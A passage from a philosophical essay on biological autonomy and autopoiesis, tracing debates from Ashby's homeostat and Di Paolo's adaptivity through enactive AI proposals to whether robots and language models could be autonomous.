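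He had supplied the missing property, adaptivity, in a 2005 paper. An organism's viability set is the set of states in which it can survive. When an adaptive system is close enough to the edge of this set, it distinguishes tendencies that lead toward the edge from those that lead away, and it changes the dangerous ones before they carry it over. Suppose the network of A and B needs at least 20 units of each to survive. It would be adaptive, in a very limited way, if it raised p to 1.2 whenever the amounts were below 40 and still falling, and kept it there until they were back at 100. With k at 1.1, the amounts would then grow back to 100 in about nine units of time.

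The homeostat comes close to meeting Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity but falls short. Its switch keeps stepping for as long as a magnet is past the limit, even if the magnet is already on its way back. Because the switch responds to the magnet's position and not its direction, it can discard a good setting. But the definition is broad enough to include systems that respond only to harm that has already occurred, and systems that succeed only in a rough statistical sense. Di Paolo also credits Ashby with the idea of a second, regulating loop. Ashby had therefore already studied much of what adaptivity adds to autopoiesis.

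Froese and colleagues suggest a practical reason for introducing precariousness and adaptivity. They think autopoietic theory failed to connect with mainstream biology mainly because researchers found it hard to derive specific working hypotheses from it, and they present these two concepts as ones researchers can use. Precariousness does seem to suggest an experiment in which researchers isolate a process and see whether it runs down.

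### The 2013 exchange over passive life

Stefano Franchi treated the homeostat's passivity as worth exploring. In *Homeostats for the 21st Century* (2013), published in *Constructivist Foundations* with several commentaries, he proposed that the homeostat embodies a conception of life as "passive-contingent" and called for experiments with updated versions of the machine to find out what such life would be like.

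Froese, in *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, shared this reading of the homeostat but replied that living beings actively pursue goals. Matthew Egbert objected to the word "passive" itself, arguing in *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* that a living system has to work to stay within its limits. For example, a mammal in a cool room constantly loses heat, so it has to keep burning fuel to hold its temperature steady. Inman Harvey made a related point in *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby*, where he distinguished the stasis of homeostasis from the activity of the organism.

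Egbert also argued that Ashby built the homeostat to study adaptivity, which is related to autonomy but distinct from it. If so, Ashby's work neither supports nor contradicts modern theories of biological autonomy, and Egbert recommended studying where the two properties overlap. This seems the fairest view of the homeostat, because it shows that a system can recover from changes its builder did not plan for and was never meant to show how a system could make its own parts. But Egbert's argument doesn't excuse Ashby's larger claim that living things differ from pendulums only in scale, which is about life in general.

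Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the two editions of *Design for a Brain*, which David Vernon discussed in his commentary, *Interpreting Ashby*. Vernon also warned readers not to treat the homeostat as Ashby's final account of homeostasis or as an adequate model of the brain.

In his *Author's Response*, Franchi asked for care with the concept of passivity and said that he had proposed a theoretical exploration, not a metaphysical thesis about life in general. This leaves Froese with less to refute, since one can explore what passive life would be like without believing that any organism lives that way. Three years later, in *General Homeostasis, Passive Life, and the Challenge to Autonomy* (2016), Franchi argued that the contrast between autonomy and heteronomy does not adequately capture Ashby's conception of life. He traced the contrast back to Plato and Aristotle,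 and noted that Jonas built on Kant's version to deny that a target-seeking torpedo acts autonomously.

### From self-maintenance to purpose

Froese's claim that organisms pursue goals is stronger than Egbert's claim that they are active, since a waterfall is active too. Enactive writers have tried to derive goals from how organisms maintain themselves. In one version, which the philosopher Evan Thompson adopted from Varela, a bacterium's movements depend on what it senses, and what it senses depends on how it moves. Sugar is an ordinary molecule, but it is food for the bacterium because the bacterium needs it to maintain itself. On this view, the bacterium gives its surroundings a value they do not have on their own and directs its behaviour toward them.

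Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, deny that this follows. They start from the loop of sensing and movement, which both Thompson and Maturana regard as closed. Unlike an arrow, a closed loop has no beginning and doesn't point toward anything. An observer can treat sensing as the start and movement as the end, but could equally well do the opposite. If the bacterium really is directed toward the sugar, something other than the closed loop must make it so.

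Thompson could answer that the bacterium responds to sugar and not to everything else around it. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame is selective too. Oxygen keeps it burning, while nitrogen and argon make no difference to it, yet nobody concludes that the flame values or seeks oxygen. They admit that closure and selective response might together imply purpose, but think enactivists need to explain why, since neither property implies it alone.

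A defender of the enactive view could say that the flame lacks adaptivity, which Villalobos and Ward mention but set aside. The flame does nothing to keep itself from going out when oxygen runs short, whereas a bacterium changes direction when sugar runs short. Nave's counterexample to this answer is a robot programmed to play swingball, a game in which players hit a ball tied to a pole. The robot's stroke keeps the ball circling, and the ball's return triggers the next stroke, so each process would stop without the other. Together they are operationally closed and precarious. If the robot also adjusts its stroke to the wind, the system begins to look adaptive as well. Nave thinks it would still be wrong to credit the system with goals of its own.

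Nave objects that neither the strokes nor the swinging ball helps to secure the electricity that powers the robot, and that the robot, ball and pole would all survive if the game stopped. The usual definition of autonomy concerns processes, and so presupposes the structures in which they occur. Nave's remedy comes from the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno, who apply closure to constraints. A constraint affects a process but is not changed by it over the period in question. For example, a pendulum's string constrains the swing but stays the same length. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction that it speeds up. A set of constraints is closed if each depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it. The robot's arm and the game's pole and string do not meet this condition, but a cell's enzymes and membrane do, because the cell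 has to keep replacing them and needs each to replace the other.

Nave makes the same point about the control centre that balances Britain's electricity grid. The centre runs on the electricity it regulates, so if it failed for long enough it would shut itself down. But its transistors and wires would remain, and it could resume once the power returned, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart. Bacterial spores complicate the contrast because they can survive for years with hardly any metabolism and then revive, so in some organisms structure depends less on activity than the example suggests.

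Closure of constraints is a better test for life than operational closure under precarious conditions, since it excludes the swingball game for a reason that concerns how organisms exist. It also explains where an organism's limits come from. Nave quotes Mossio and Bich's observation that the usual definition of a homeostatic mechanism does not distinguish limits chosen by a designer from limits that are the system's own conditions of existence. Ashby chose the homeostat's 45-degree limit and could have chosen 50 without any effect on its parts, whereas no one chose the body temperature at which a mammal dies.

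Nave goes further and says that only systems with this kind of closure have their own existence as the goal of their operations. This again raises the question that Villalobos and Ward put to Thompson. Someone could agree that a bacterium must take in sugar or disintegrate, and that its activity rebuilds the structures that make that activity possible, but still describe this as Maturana would, without mentioning goals. To get from a need to a goal, one must add that having a goal, at least in its simplest form, means working to meet the conditions of one's own existence. That is a reasonable proposal about what "goal" means, but no experiment on bacteria could establish it.

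Enactive writers also have an argument that does not depend on closure. People know from experience what it is to have purposes, and since other organisms are also alive, it would be odd to assume that none of them have purposes. Villalobos and Ward trace this outlook to Jonas and leave open whether it can be justified. Nave does not expect to convince anyone determined to reduce subjectivity to "atoms and the void".

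## What the argument implies for artificial agents

According to Bich and Arnellos, Froese and Stewart's 2010 paper bases its argument about machines on the homeostat and the self-repairing robot, and uses it to criticize a theory of life. The proposals about artificial agents discussed below come from work each did with other people, and the two did not always agree. Stewart and Paul Bourgine argued in 2004 that a system can be cognitive without being autopoietic, and Froese criticized them for it in 2009. It would therefore be a mistake to read a single programme for artificial intelligence into the 2010 paper.

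### A robot with its sensors swapped

A simulated robot from 2000 shows how much Ashby's idea can achieve without self-production. Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* describes the robot, which had a left and a right light sensor and a small neural network to drive its motors. It had to approach a series of lights, each of which went out after a while and was replaced by another some distance away. Each neuron had a target range for its firing rate. When the rate left that range, a rule changed the strengths of the neuron's incoming connections until the rate returned. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies the better candidates with small random changes, selected robots both for reaching the lights and for keeping their neurons in range.

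Di Paolo then swapped the two sensors, so a robot that turned toward whichever side looked brighter would now turn away from the light. The robots could no longer find it. In most cases the swap pushed neurons out of their ranges, so the connections started to change. After a long period of poor performance, robots began to find the lights again. They also adapted to drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, add that only some of the robots recovered from the swap, but that evolution had not exposed them to any of these disruptions. They compare the result with people who wear goggles that distort their vision and eventually adjust, which Taylor had earlier explained by Ashby's ultrastability.

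It is not obvious why calming the neurons should bring the robot back to the light. Suppose, as a simplification, that θ is the angle between the robot's heading and the light, and that the robot turns according to

dθ/dt = −wθ

where w is the strength of the connection from sensors to motors. With w = 1 the error shrinks. Swapping the sensors changes the equation to dθ/dt = wθ, and a small error now doubles about every 0.69 units of time. If the changes in the network drive w below zero, the robot turns toward the light again. But they might also stop at w = 0, where the neurons could be perfectly calm and the robot would drive straight on, ignoring every light.

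Froese and Ziemke make the same criticism in general terms. They call the link between internal stability and successful behaviour "largely arbitrary", because a network can bring its firing rates back into range while the robot goes on failing. In the robots that recovered, evolution had happened to link the two. Di Paolo chose the task and made firing rates the essential variables, and artificial evolution set the rule for changing connections. That rule improves on Ashby's table of random numbers, but a robot whose neurons never returned to their ranges would lose only its score.

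### Two principles for enactive AI

Froese and Ziemke proposed design principles to describe what such robots lack. The first is that a system must produce its own identity as a system, at least "at some level of description". The second is that it must be able to regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint, a limit it must stay within to survive. Di Paolo's robot meets the second principle in a weak form, since its limits came from outside. In the strong form, the limits must arise from the system's self-production, so a system cannot meet this form without also meeting the first principle.

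A body and a feedback loop are not enough to satisfy the first principle. A thermostat has feedback, but its "agenda" belongs to its designer. Adding a component and labelling it a motivation does not help either. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot by Parisi with two extra inputs, for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but the labels come from an observer. This objection alone might seem to rule out animals too, because an observer could also redescribe the signals in an animal's brain. Their better argument is that an organism is no longer an organism once its activity ends, whereas a robot is the same robot whether it is switched on or off.

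They call the first principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI because it rules out the two usual ways of making an agent. An engineer who designs an agent also decides what counts as the agent, and so does one who evolves it, since an evolutionary algorithm needs individuals to select among. The remaining option is to design conditions in which an agent forms itself.

Bourgine and Stewart had set a lower bar for cognition. They imagined a robot on a table top that counts as cognitive as long as it keeps moving and does not fall off. Froese and Ziemke reply by adding a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to it. This reply works against a definition that accepts any constraint, but less well against the original constraint,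 because a fall might smash the robot.

A harder case is EcoBot-II, a real robot powered by microbes that digest raw biomass in on-board fuel cells. Froese and Ziemke agree with its builders that it is a partnership of robot and microbes, and that it has no metabolism of its own. But they also imagine a version that gathers all its own food. The foraging and the microbes would then sustain each other, and neither could continue without the other. They suggest that this pattern of activity, not the robot, would be autonomous. Nave's objection to the swingball robot seems to apply here too, since the chassis, motors and circuits would outlast the pattern.

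### Can a simulation produce itself?

A year earlier, in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, Froese and Di Paolo (2008) had tried to get around the problem of predefined agents. They proposed treating the evolved entities as mere components instead of agents, so that an autonomous system might emerge from their interaction.

Their model had two identical components that could move left or right along an endless line. Each had a three-neuron network and a single sensor, which switched on when the components' centres were less than 20 units apart but did not detect the other's speed or direction. Because the components faced opposite ways, a fixed rule such as always moving to one's own left would have moved them apart. The algorithm ran for 5,000 generations on a population of 40 candidate solutions and favoured those whose components made contact farthest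 from where they started. In the successful solutions, the components found each other and travelled together, oscillating so that they kept crossing.

To test whether the pattern depended on both components, Froese and Di Paolo recorded one of them during a successful run, then restarted the run from the same conditions with the recording in its place. After some initial contact, the live component and the recording moved past each other and headed in opposite directions. The joint movement therefore required each component to respond to the other.

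The pattern is also unlike anything in the homeostat. Each network has one resting state when its sensor is on and another when the sensor is off. As the network approaches either state, the component's movement switches the sensor, so the network moves toward the other state and reaches neither. The homeostat succeeds when it comes to rest, but this pattern would end if either component came to rest. Froese and Di Paolo wonder whether autonomy in general might work this way. The idea is attractive, but two components are limited evidence for such a general claim.

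Froese and Di Paolo measured the model against Varela's 1979 definition of an autonomous system, which requires processes that depend on one another for their generation and form a recognizable unity in the space where they exist. The model meets the first requirement only if the oscillations count as the processes, since nothing in the model produces the neural networks. Froese and Di Paolo conclude that it fails the second, because the pair has nothing else to interact with and its movement doesn't clearly affect whether it persists. They propose adding other objects to the line. That might allow the model to meet the second requirement, but it still wouldn't produce its own components. The Artificial Life XI conference rejected the work, and they published it as a Sussex research report.

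Simulated chemistry comes closer. Bourgine and Stewart modelled a hollow sphere with a membrane of C particles. A particles drift in from outside, and the membrane's inner surface helps pairs of them combine into B particles. The C particles gradually decay and leave holes, and a B particle that hits a hole turns into a new C particle and patches it. The membrane therefore helps make the material that renews it. In another model, by Ikegami and Suzuki, the membrane breaks and mends more often on the side facing away from the food, so the whole cell moves slowly toward the food. Froese and Ziemke count both models as satisfying the first of their two principles, but wrote in 2009 that nobody had yet made a system that satisfied both principles.

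Froese and Stewart say it is still contentious whether such a simulation is itself autonomous, and they prefer to treat models as aids to explanation. There is good reason to doubt that it is, because the rules do not depend on the pattern they produce, as in Bittorio. A simulated C decays because a line of code removes it, and the code, the processor and the memory all remain if the sphere disappears. The computer keeps the whole process going. A defender could appeal to the phrase "at some level of description" and insist that the membrane really does come from B at the level of the simulated particles, but that description leaves the computer out.

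By 2023, Froese and colleagues had moved from autopoiesis to a more abstract model of biological regulation, the self-optimizing network. Such a network repeatedly settles into a state from different starting points, each time adjusting its connections to reinforce the state it has reached. It gradually settles into states that satisfy more of its constraints at once.

### Schwitzgebel's robot

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that ordinary engineering could produce a minimally autopoietic machine. He is responding to people such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubt that AI could be conscious partly because it is not autopoietic. Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that moves toward light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power. When it detects a fault, for example in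 its leg, it orders a new part, checks that the part is compatible, and installs it. If it had three processors, it could eject a faulty one and run on the other two until a replacement arrived. It also monitors and repairs the plastic shell that separates it from its surroundings.

This is a much better candidate than the self-repairing robot of the 2010 paper, but self-production remains a difficulty because it has its parts delivered. Schwitzgebel replies that people also depend on vitamins and amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and that the robot might at least join three pieces into a leg. The comparison with food is weaker than it looks, because an amino acid does none of an enzyme's work until a cell has built it into one, whereas a new processor arrives able to do everything the old one did. The robot assembles itself from parts made in factories that don't depend on it. Joining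 pieces into a leg is a small step toward production, and one can imagine further steps until the robot contained the factory. It is hard to say at which step autopoiesis would begin, so Schwitzgebel's objection is a fair one.

The electromagnets seem designed to make the robot precarious, and they do so for the robot as a whole but not for its parts. After a power cut, the modules would lie in a heap on the floor, still intact, and someone could reassemble them the following year. Schwitzgebel answers this too, by suggesting that the robot might live in acid that eats its shell, which it keeps recoating from a bag of lacquer. The coating would then be precarious, but because of the acid rather than its own material, and the processors would be no more precarious than before. If every part decayed by itself and the robot rebuilt each from raw material, the objection would no longer apply.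 But the machine would then have something very like a metabolism, and could hardly be called a standard AI system.

Schwitzgebel therefore seems right that nothing in the definition of autopoiesis restricts it to carbon chemistry. He cites Maturana and Varela's own statement that a machine's organization does not specify the properties of its components. He is less convincing when he suggests that a desktop computer may already qualify because it checks itself for errors, updates its software and repels viruses, since none of these activities produces physical components such as chips.

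He sees no reason why consciousness should require autopoiesis, but he sets the question aside and argues only that such a requirement would not exclude AI in principle. This is separate from Froese and Stewart's question about life. A being could have either consciousness or self-production without the other, unless some further argument connects the two.

### Language models and closure

Rubin and colleagues apply the test of organizational closure to large language models. They accept that these systems are no longer simple input-output devices. A model can change its behaviour during a conversation while its parameters stay fixed, and training on human feedback gives it stable tendencies that may look like goals. Rubin and colleagues call such features "engineered approximations of closure". They argue that these loops circulate information but do not regenerate the hardware, energy supply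 or training objectives they depend on, so the systems remain heteronomous.

That follows from the definition of organizational closure and is hard to dispute. Rubin and colleagues also defend a far more ambitious thesis, that no algorithm can fully capture how living things produce the conditions of their own existence. One of their arguments, which builds on Rosen, assumes that a computation must finish after a finite number of steps, whereas life does not. But an operating system can run indefinitely, and so could a simulation of a cell. Rubin and colleagues call their conclusions on this point provisional. We don't have to settle what is computable to see that a language model does not make its own processors, so the verdict on language models does not depend on these conclusions.

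Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, writing from Sussex, where Froese and Di Paolo had worked, take the opposing view. In *Strange (mental) machines*, a paper for the 2025 Artificial Life conference, they argue that the mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour existed before life and are not exclusive to it. They reason that an organism can respond appropriately only if its responses are consistent, and that anything consistent in this way can be described computationally. They cite chemical reactions that perform computations with no living system present. They call such properties "protocognitive" and reserve "cognitive" for the intelligence of living things.

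Froese and Stewart also raise a problem for adaptivity. If an organism evaluates its own condition through changes in its structure, something must evaluate those changes in turn, and so on without end. They ask why we should speak of a mind if blind mechanisms do the evaluating. The regress challenges the stronger enactive claim that adaptive regulation gives things a meaning for the organism. It leaves adaptivity as a bare capacity intact, because a network can raise its production whenever its supplies are low and falling without anything further having to evaluate its condition.

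Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues disagree with Rubin and colleagues less than it first appears. They ask what kind of mechanism produces a response, while Rubin and colleagues ask what produces that mechanism. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues do not equate a robot's intelligence with an animal's, because different hardware poses different problems even when the task is the same. They also do not think that a system runs a program merely because a program can describe it, and they leave open the possibility that some processes in living things are not algorithmic.

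### Skill at tasks and autonomy

In *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive* (2013), Froese wrote that heteronomy lies at the core of computationalism, the view that cognition is computation, and explains its "persistent failure to construct life-like agents". AI agents now use tools, act on the results and draw on what they learned in earlier sessions, as Rubin and colleagues describe (2026). Whether this counts against Froese depends on what "life-like" means. If it means behaving flexibly, the failure he described is now much less persistent. If it means producing oneself, these agents leave his claim as it was, because nobody built them to do that.

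A criterion of autonomy concerns how a system comes to exist and where its limits come from, neither of which is measured by a task score. Froese and Ziemke mention *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives in surroundings that hardly ever change and has largely lost its abilities to act and adapt. It makes its own parts but would fail almost any test of skill. An AI agent may pass the same tests while depending on others for every component. Egbert's *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* makes a related distinction between adaptivity and autonomy.

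Froese and Ziemke also expected self-producing systems to be more robust, and thought that autonomy would help a machine with the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which facts matter in a given situation. This practical case for building autonomous agents weakens as agents without autonomy get better at coping with unfamiliar situations. To test whether a system meets the criterion for autonomy, one would instead stop its activity and see what happens to its parts. When an operator shuts down an AI agent, its parameters stay on the disk and the processors can start on another job.
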